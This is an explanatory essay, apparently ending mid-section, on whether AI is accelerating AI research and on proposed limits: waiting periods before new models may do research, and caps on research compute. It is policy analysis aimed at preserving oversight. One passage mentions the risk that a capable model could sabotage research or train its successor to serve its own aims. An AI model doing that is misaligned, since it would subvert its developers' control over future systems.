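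In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the phrase to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their argument starts with the size of the workforce a company could create.

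OpenAI alone can generate an estimated ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

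Chan and colleagues accept that several things could hold this workforce back. Computing power may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs take months. A company can avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run. Data may be harder to obtain, because the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Companies therefore increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. This works well in mathematics and coding, but progress in a field such as biology may have to wait for physical experiments.

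The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR strengthened the case for rapid progress when it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used in training, so if AI doubled the overall pace through software alone, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding those improvements takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine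 times as fast, the square of the software speed-up. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because a company that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert.

Cotra's assumption about experiments, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the growth equation, also gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation. If β is about 1 and the company's stock of chips is fixed, r is 0.5, and progress slows even after full automation. To avoid this, each doubling of software quality would have to raise research effort more than fourfold, which is possible if better models can do work that no number of weaker ones could do. The comparison is rough because the value of β comes from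 other data, but it shows that a large speed-up need not lead to a larger one later.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that coding ability will lead to self-improvement at all. Companies train models on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and measure progress with similar tests. Code suits this training especially well. Better scores on such tasks do not show that a model has become better at choosing a research question or recognising that an approach has failed. Salvaggio cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents handled the engineering but failed at open-ended research.

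Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, since people still choose the signal that defines what counts as better in a loop, and change it when it stops being useful. A large group of agents may not supply the missing variety, because they are copies with the same training and tend to settle on the same ideas. In Prime Intellect's contest, even different models mostly found similar improvements, which offers some support for this.

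Coding assistance could also greatly speed up one part of research while only modestly speeding up the whole. If writing code takes a third of the time in a research project, then even an AI that reduced that time to nothing would make the project only 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the company to remove 90 per cent of the total time, including most of the waiting, checking and deciding.

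The sceptical argument is strongest for research that requires new ideas, and weaker for the many parts of AI development that consist of improving a measurable quantity, such as the time a training run takes. If those parts drive most progress, AI could accelerate its own development for some time without being good at open-ended research. Fist and Khan consider the present evidence unclear. They think that capabilities might only keep growing at the current rate, but that a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation.

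METR's year of data cannot settle the dispute, because a one-time gain and a feedback loop look alike at first. If AI takes over coding and then stops improving at research, the company gets a lasting increase in research effort, but its pace jumps and then slowly returns to the old rate as the easier ideas run out. In a strong feedback loop, the pace keeps rising. Anthropic's pace over the next year or two should therefore be better evidence of how strong the feedback is than the single doubling so far.

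### What the feedback means for a speed limit

Suppose a rule prevented a company from improving its software faster than at the start of the worked example, so that each doubling took at least 4.5 months. In the accelerating case, nine doublings would take 40.5 months instead of 17. People would have about 23 more months to prepare for the more capable models, but would also wait that much longer for their benefits. In the fading case, no doubling takes less than 4.5 months, so the rule would not slow progress. If the sceptics are right, the rule would therefore gain no time and require little more than the work of measuring progress.

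Other limits would slow research even if the feedback were weak. A company that could not use its newest model for research would lose some help with coding. On METR's figures, taking away all AI assistance would reduce Anthropic's pace from 1.9 times its earlier rate to about 1.2 times. Losing only the newest model would presumably reduce it by less. A cap on research compute would also slow experiments that people designed and ran themselves.

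If the feedback is strong, a government has little time to respond. In the accelerating case, the pace is 2.7 times the original after twelve months and ten times about five months later. A government that waited for a year of clear data before starting to write a law would probably be too late.

One alternative is to agree on a threshold in advance. Fist and Khan think that specific thresholds could help people who disagree about automation reach a compromise. The early sign that Davidson proposed, three years' worth of software progress in eighteen months, is also a doubling of pace. METR may have seen something close to this at Anthropic, though over twelve months and against a later baseline. But reasonable analyses of the same company's data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company near a threshold of 2 could plausibly argue that it was still below the threshold.

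## Making a new model wait before it does research

A waiting period avoids that argument because it keeps a new model out of capabilities research for a set time, however fast the company is moving. Researchers use an older model in the meantime. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, quotes Amodei's description of the rule as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Several versions of the rule now exist, and they differ in length and in other ways.

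### Versions of the rule

Anthropic adopted a short wait as a trial in November 2026. The wait starts when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For the next 14 days, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The trial is voluntary, so Anthropic judges which models advance the frontier. Amodei called the wait an experiment that may get longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The wait is separate from the company's six-week delay to its next main training run.

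Amodei proposes that a law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During the wait, the developer of any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. Other uses would remain legal, so staff could still let the new model use their accounts or work on their safety research. In the passage, which Lifland reprints, Amodei does not specify when the wait would begin.

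The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of nine months from the end of a model's training. Until then, the model could not conduct AI research or assist with it. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Besides the slower pace, the group sees a benefit in delaying by nine months any opportunity for a very capable model to sabotage research, or to train its successor to serve its own aims instead of its developer's, as such a model might do.

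Anna Wang (2026) sets out more precise terms in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The waiting period for each checkpoint, or saved version of a model, starts when the company files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. If the weights change, the hash no longer matches, so the company cannot file one version and later use a better one. The auditor can check this without a copy of the model.

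Wang would start with a 10-day wait and possibly raise it to 90 days. Until the wait ends, the company may use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing, which rules out both the accounts and the research. Wang exempts further training of the checkpoint itself, and applies the rule only above a minimum level of capability so that it does not cover many harmless models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a model was already causing damage and the company had just trained a corrected one. The body that set the rule would then confirm or revoke the permission.

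*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) allows for a rule based on capability rather than age, under which a company may use new models for research if they are no more capable than the ones it trained a certain number of months ago. This would be less burdensome, but a company could still train a new model that matches the old one's ability and needs a fraction of the compute to run, and then use many more copies on the same chips.

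Lifland and Dean also describe a freeze, in which the permitted level of capability never rises. In the growth equation, research effort would then stop growing unless the company added people or chips, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could sustain a freeze only at a fairly high level of capability.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that a company be allowed to use only publicly available models for its own research. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule would have kept Anthropic's researchers from using the stronger model. It would also give a company a reason to release a model early, because the company couldn't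 use the model for research until it was released.

### How a delay slows accelerating progress

During a waiting period, the company can still do research with the best model it is already allowed to use, so it loses only the new model's advantage over that one. This loss is larger when the company's models are improving quickly.

The growth equation gives a simple illustration. Suppose AI does all the research, and set λ = 2 and β = 1, which makes the feedback somewhat stronger than most estimates suggest. Software quality, A, then follows

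dA/dt = A²

Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1.

Now suppose a rule makes every improvement wait 0.25 units of time before it can contribute to research. The pace at any moment then depends on the value of A as it stood 0.25 earlier:

dA/dt = A(t − 0.25)²

Suppose A was 1 before the start. Until time 0.25, the researchers have only the original software, so progress stays at a pace of 1 and A rises to 1.25. From time 0.25 to 0.5, the quality of the software they use rises from 1 to 1.25, so the pace rises from 1 to about 1.56 and A reaches 1.57.

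| Time | A without a wait | A with a wait of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.57 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.06 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.87 |
| 1.25 | – | 4.35 |
| 1.5 | – | 7.51 |

With the wait, A stays finite however long the process runs. In each period of 0.25, the pace depends only on the values A reached in the previous period. Those values are finite, so the pace is too.

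The wait slows progress by the largest factor when progress is fastest. Without the wait, A takes 0.5 units of time to rise from 1 to 2 and 0.125 to rise from 4 to 8. With it, the first doubling takes 0.73, about one and a half times as long, and the later one takes 0.32, more than two and a half times as long.

In the earlier accelerating case, when software quality doubles every four and a half months, a 60-day-old model is about three quarters as good as the newest. When quality doubles every half month, the same model is only about a fifteenth as good. With a 14-day wait, the model would be 93 per cent as good at the slower rate and about half as good at the faster one. A rule in force from the start would delay such rapid doublings, so a company under it would not face the larger gap as soon.

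### How much time a wait gains

Gould and Bostock estimated the effect by adding waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

Both delays are longer than the wait because the loss recurs with each new model. Each model is slightly worse, or arrives slightly later, than it would have if the newest AI had helped to build it, and it then contributes less to building the next one. In the illustration, A reaches 2 about 0.23 units of time late, 4 about 0.45 late and 8 about 0.65 late, so each doubling adds a little less than one wait to the delay. The company would lose much more if research stopped altogether during the wait.

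Shorter waits produce more delay per day of waiting. Gould and Bostock's 14-day wait produced 2.6 days of delay for each day, while the 60-day wait produced 2.1. The illustration follows the same pattern. If the wait, w, is very short, A reaches level X about 2w × ln X late, where ln is the natural logarithm. For X = 8, that delay is about 4.2 times the wait, compared with 2.6 times when w is 0.25. The ratio falls because a long wait slows progress so much that the older model is less out of date than it would otherwise have been.

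Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay at two earlier milestones:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The wait delays the first milestone by about the length of the wait and the second by about twice that, so about half the time gained comes after AI has taken over the research. The AI Futures Project considers time at that stage especially valuable. The results agree well with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both sets of results come from versions of the same model.

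Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he hoped for. Their estimated delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. At the same rate, a company would have to wait about 174 days to delay superintelligence by a year, and the true figure would be higher because longer waits gain less per day. The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who proposed the waiting period alongside other limits and wanted an agency to be able to extend it. But the initial 60 to 90 days would not gain a year on their own.

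In Lifland's runs, the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use smaller improvements immediately and the law would gain less time than the table suggests. The figures are also medians of wide ranges.

*AI Takeoff* (Ron Bodkin, 2026) explains that the underlying model makes assumptions too. It takes growth in computing power from a fixed forecast, so faster progress in the model does not lead companies to buy more chips. It also assumes that AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) improves quickly, by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

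Bodkin built a rival model that separates two kinds of taste. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, which AI can learn from repeated trials. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. Bodkin assumes the second kind improves by only half a standard deviation a year. With that change, the projected arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

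This 20-month difference is much larger than the effect of any wait that Gould and Bostock tested. Their estimate need not be off by as much, because they compared two runs of one model and an error in the date could affect both runs equally. But if Bodkin is right, the pace of research depends less on having the newest AI, so a waiting period would probably gain less time.

A wait can also help with testing, even if it barely delays superintelligence. Outside testers have had little time with recent models before release. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Fourteen days would be an improvement, although Anthropic does not promise that time to outside testers in its trial. Wang expects the necessary wait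 to grow, because some faults appear only when a model works in a large group, carries out a long task or builds up memories.

### Models that never finish training

A rule that starts the waiting period when training ends works only if training has a clear end, and it may not. A company can finish the main training run, use the model for a while, train it further on new problems and repeat this many times. Each update may be small, but after several months the model can be far more capable than the original.

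If the waiting period never restarts, a company can let an early version complete it and then improve that version freely. The nine-month rule would then have almost no effect, since a model that first finished training nine months ago could contain last week's improvements. If every change restarts the waiting period, as under the California bill, a company has to leave a version unchanged for the whole period before its researchers can use it, though it can train a separate copy in the meantime.

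Wang's rule amounts to the second approach with a record of each version. Suppose the wait is 30 days and the company files a new checkpoint every week. The first becomes available for research on day 30 and the next on day 37. Researchers continue to get a new version every week, but it is always at least 30 days old. The company does not have to declare that training has finished, and the auditor only has to compare fingerprints and dates.

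The rule still has to specify which models must wait. A company could divide a large improvement into ten small ones and argue that none of them made the model significantly more capable. Wang addresses this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Small gains then add up, and once a version's total gain is large enough, the whole model family comes under the rule. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. Someone must still measure capability and decide how large an improvement counts as substantial, so the waiting period has some of the same difficulties as a threshold.

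### Work saved up during the wait

Researchers can prepare for the end of a wait by listing the tasks they most want the new model for, such as finding a fault that the old one has missed, and doing other work first. Whether this defeats the rule depends on how long the wait is compared with the time between models.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days. Under a 14-day wait, its researchers use the second-newest model for 14 days out of every 60 and the newest for the other 46. If the tasks that need the newest model take up no more than about three quarters of their time, they can do all of those tasks in the 46 days and lose little. They could also use the 14 days to prepare data or to start a long training run, which needs many chips but little help from AI researchers.

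This is not possible with a 60-day wait, because the company finishes its next model on the day the previous one becomes available. Its researchers are always one model behind. Postponing a task gets them a better model than they have today, but never the best one the company has built. Under the nine-month rule they would be four or five models behind. Scheduling therefore weakens Anthropic's trial much more than it would weaken Amodei's proposed law. That would change if new models started to arrive every two weeks, because a 14-day wait would then also keep the researchers one model behind.

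Clearing the backlog also takes computing power. If the company keeps its chips busy with the old model's experiments during the wait, the postponed experiments will have to share those chips with new ones afterwards. The company can catch up quickly only if it has spare chips or can take some from other work.

Exempting safety research from the wait may be a more serious problem. A safety team could ask the new model to explain why a training run became unstable, and the answer might help the company train a more capable successor. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, which would make it hard for a regulator to separate the two. One of its suggestions is to let AI do safety research only on computing power whose results the company must publish, so that competitors share any benefit.

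A company could also get round the rule through its customers. It might sell access to a new model immediately, keep records of the model's work for customers and train the next model on them. The AI Futures Project raised this possibility when discussing limits on computing power, and proposed that companies agree not to train on such records or buy AI-generated data from outsiders. Lifland and Dean distinguish a lag that covers only a company's internal use from a "uniform" one that also covers outside users. A uniform lag would prevent more of these workarounds, but the regulator would have to know what customers were using the model for.

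### Whether the wait should also stop training

Under Wang's rule, a company can keep training a checkpoint while it waits for permission to use it, so the company could be several versions ahead by the time testers finish with the first. A stricter rule would forbid the company from training the next checkpoint until the wait for the current one is over.

Wang rejects the stricter rule because it would discourage companies from submitting checkpoints for testing. Each submission would stop training for days or weeks, so a company would do best to submit only the final version, and testers would not be able to see when a fault first appeared. Under Wang's version, frequent submissions give a company's researchers newer models to use, so the company has a commercial reason to have its models tested often.

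The other reason is that researchers would continue to find better training methods while training was paused. When it resumed, the company could apply all of them together, and the next model might improve on the last by much more than any earlier model did. Wang calls this build-up an algorithmic overhang. Testers could find a sudden jump harder to deal with than the same improvement spread over several checkpoints. But the company would make up only part of the lost time, because researchers cannot fully develop a method without training models with it. If the aim is to gain as much time as possible, this is a weaker objection than the first.

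Allowing training to continue has a drawback that Wang's reasons do not remove. If training a model on its own attempts at problems counts as continuing to train the checkpoint's own weights, the model could keep improving itself throughout the wait, even though it could not write any code for its successor. The waiting period slows the generation loop only where one model helps to build another, so it has less effect on a company that gains more from training a model on its own work.

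A narrower restriction could deal with this without stopping all training. For example, the auditor could require a company to pause training when a checkpoint improves by more than an agreed amount, or when tests find a dangerous fault. Amodei separately proposes that the government be able to block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. With such a power, the routine wait could exclude training, and the company would have to stop training only when testers had found a reason.

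## Capping the computing power spent on research

A cap on research compute limits the experiments a company can run, whether a person or an AI agent designs them. A waiting period restricts which models may do research, but a company can still run as many experiments as its chips allow. If the cap also covers training, a company cannot avoid it by continuing to train a model that is waiting for permission to do research.

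Experiments use most of the research compute at leading companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90 per cent went into training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

With fewer chips, a company has to run fewer experiments, make them smaller or wait longer for each result. In the extreme case of an agent with a single chip, *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of research agents, explains that the agent's search stalls during any compute-heavy experiment because no new results come in. Agents also need chips to run on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that more computing power means more AI agents doing research as well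 as more experiments in parallel, so a cap that covers agents reduces both.

### Operations, chips and shares

A regulator can cap the number of operations a company performs in a given period, the number of chips it owns, or the share of its computing power that it uses for research. Each type of cap affects cycle time differently.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the term "FLOP cap" for a limit on total operations and gives the example of 10²¹ FLOP a month. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs roughly that many operations in a month at 40 per cent of its peak speed. A company could use its monthly allowance over the whole month on one chip, or in about 45 minutes on a thousand. A FLOP cap therefore limits how many experiments a company can run, but not how quickly it gets each result. In the earlier illustration,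 a researcher with 100 experiments gained most by running them one after another, and a FLOP cap still allows this.

A hardware cap limits the chips themselves. Barnett's example is 5,000 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), which would allow five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. The company may run them day and night, but an experiment that needs 1,000 hours of H100 time takes at least 200 hours on five chips. The cap therefore lengthens the cycle time of every large experiment.

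A cap can limit research to a percentage of a company's computing power. California's SB 27 takes this form, according to Lifland and colleagues. The regulator does not have to work out how much computing power research needs, and large and small companies give up the same proportion. But the allowance grows whenever a company buys chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research. If a rule cut that to 5 per cent and the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for all AI chips, the company would regain its original amount of research compute in a little over two years. A regulator who wanted a lasting limit would have to keep lowering the percentage or combine it with a fixed ceiling.

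### The computing behind past innovations

To estimate how tight a cap would have to be, Barnett looked at how much computing past discoveries had taken. The study lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns from a large body of text. All 36 were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, leading models whose developers, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, published detailed accounts of how they built them. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations needed to train every model the researchers had built for it, and recorded the speed of their hardware.

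Some of the most important ideas required very little computing power. The table converts four of Barnett's estimates into H100s, assuming that each chip runs at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Time on one H100 | Hardware used, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours | 0.02 |
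| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training across many chips | negligible | – | 50 |

ZeRO is one of nine innovations, 25 per cent of the total, that took a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics. Because the result would be identical, their inventors did not need to train a whole model to check it. Some did need many chips for a short time. A cap of eight H100s would therefore have stopped ZeRO, although no FLOP cap would have.

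The number of operations behind the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone do not explain the increase.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting researchers to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

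The study counts the experiments that researchers published, but not the failed ones that led up to them or the earlier work they built on. It also misses many later tests at large scale. This matters because a small cap would have allowed the discovery of Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, but not its later use in a model with a trillion parameters. The study excludes all research on the training that follows pretraining, and it covers the closed laboratories, which work at the largest scale, only where they published their methods.

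The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Epoch AI measures an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more computing a developer would need to get the same result without it. It quotes Amodei as saying that companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. It takes almost thirteen 1.2-fold gains to equal one tenfold gain, so the half that a cap ruled out could contain much more or much less than half of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, a company limited to training small models would benefit less even from the discoveries it could still make.

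On the other hand, the researchers in Barnett's sample had little reason to save computing power. Under a cap they would run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner. Today's AI agents also waste a lot of computing power. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight leading models on research tasks with a simulated chip and found that only 52 per cent of the chip time contributed to the answer. A quarter of the runs took at least twice as long as they would have with careful scheduling. Long research projects can also use little computing power. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that studied model designs for about ten weeks on 2,400 hours of chip time, the equivalent of fewer than two chips in constant use.

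Barnett projects that, if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need substantial computing will take 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would be between a hundredth and a tenth of what companies used to train leading models in 2025. The projection may be too high, because the number of operations rises with the hardware available, and some researchers probably used more computing because they had it.

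Barnett's test of whether each discovery would have been possible is a poor guide to how a share cap would affect a large company. Under a 5 per cent cap, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could still use 50,000 of them for research, which is 50 times the projected median for 2028. It could still run almost any single experiment in Barnett's list, but it could not run as many of them. How much that matters depends on whether better researchers, or more of them, can make up for it.

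### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If AI gives a company a hundred times as many researchers, they might choose experiments so well that the company needs to run far fewer of them, or they might all be waiting for the same chips. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the work. When σ is 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

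Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula. With equal weights, it is:

E = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is research effort, as in the earlier growth equation, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the work of people and AI researchers. If K and L both start at 1, a 90 per cent cut in K has the following effect:

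| Research effort lost | Same number of researchers | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58 (substitutes) | 54% | 23% | 7% |
| σ = 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each figure compares a company under the cap with an uncapped company that has the same researchers. If computing power and researchers are substitutes, the cap's effect shrinks as AI adds researchers. If they are complements, the effect persists or grows.

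These figures assume that the cap covers only experiments. If AI does all the research and the cap also covers the agents, K, L and research effort all fall by 90 per cent, whatever the value of σ. The elasticity matters afterwards, as the company's software improves. The company can then run more AI researchers on the same chips, but its largest experiments grow along with its models, so it may not be able to run any more of those. If σ is above 1, research effort keeps growing under the cap, and progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, effort levels off, and progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If they did not, a fixed limit on research compute would prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion.

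Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and Whitfill and Wu measured how much the companies increased their use of computing per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of nearly full-size experiments a leading company could pay for, because its experiments may have to grow with its models. Such experiments became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean fixed proportions.

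Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. The first also depends on how they calculate the price of computing. Another method gives 0.89, just within the range for complements.

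More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing and labour, or at least ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiments could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves this bottleneck out of its model.

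*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how much less computing a good researcher needs. In its tests, an AI model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every test, writes the code and runs it on one H100. The researcher has 40 hours of chip time. Human experts attempted the same eight tasks, and the paper compares each model with the best of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

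If that trend continued and applied to work inside leading companies, then after about ten months better research judgement would make up for a tenfold cut in experiments, and a capped company would be back to its earlier pace. It would still be slower than an uncapped company, which would have the same improved researchers and ten times the chips.

There are good reasons to doubt that the trend applies so widely. The tasks had clear scores and quick results, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the advantage of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth did not accelerate. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a newly invented method. The tests also measured experiments run one after another on a single chip, whereas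 companies run many large ones in parallel.

Computing power is not the main constraint on some current agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved an agent from older chips to eight H100s and found no consistent improvement in the agent's papers. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent designed its experiments badly, and faster chips did not help with that. A moderate cap would therefore do little to hinder such an agent, but it would hinder agents more once they became good enough to make full use of the chips.

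Complementarity seems more likely for ideas that researchers must test in large training runs, and substitution for those they can test on small models. A company under a cap would presumably shift towards ideas it can test on small models, so the cap would slow it less than its current mix of work suggests. But the cap would still slow progress now. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, and that this gain would have to be at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. On those figures, today's pace still depends on growing inputs, and a cap would restrict computing power, which is one of the most important.

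### The 70/25/5 rule

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule on how companies divide their computing power. At least 70 per cent would go to running models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research whose results the company publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, including training, experiments and the agents that do research.

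The first minimum is meant to let companies keep earning money from the chips they take away from research. The group's proposed agreement not to train on records of customer use would keep this work from contributing to research. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers such checks necessary for almost any limit on research.

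In Larsen and Dean's example, 7 per cent of the company's computing power is idle because chips are broken, newly installed or held in reserve. If the percentages applied to every chip the company owned, idle chips alone could use up more than the 5 per cent allowed for capabilities, so the rule would have to count only chips in use or allow for some downtime.

### Publication instead of classification

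Without a publication requirement, a regulator would have to separate safety research from the capabilities work it is usually mixed with. For example, a method for finding out why a model gives wrong answers can make the model safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project adds that a company knows far more about its work than the regulator does.

Having to publish the work gives a company less reason to misuse its safety allocation. It could still use the allocation to look for a more efficient training method, but it would pay for all the computing and then have to give the result to its competitors. It would do better to use its 5 per cent for that work and keep the result secret. The regulator therefore doesn't have to judge what the work is for. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published it, which is easier. Publication also lets outsiders notice flagrant abuse.

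Companies would publish their results and code by default, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public. The group would begin with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it towards 25 per cent once the system worked. A company could also give the computing power reserved for safety to outside safety organisations.

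If a company must publish the details of its safety experiments, it may refuse to use its best models and training code in them, and experiments on older systems may miss the faults of the newest. Requiring more publication therefore weakens the incentive to disguise capabilities work as safety research, but may also make the safety research less relevant. Mandatory publication makes capabilities research less profitable but no less effective, because every competitor can use any better training method that a company finds with its safety allocation. The AI Futures Project considers another approach competitive with this one. Auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company's main models would gain from it.

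By November, two of the group's members, Larsen and Dean, had gone back to classifying research. Under their proposal, AI systems and people sort a company's work into capabilities and everything else. Any project that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, and so towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. This avoids the problem of mixed projects but could discourage useful safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, suggests that each company still regularly publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. Readers could spot mislabelled work, but competitors would not get its results, so the company would still profit from any mislabelled project that escaped notice.

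### How much slower research would be

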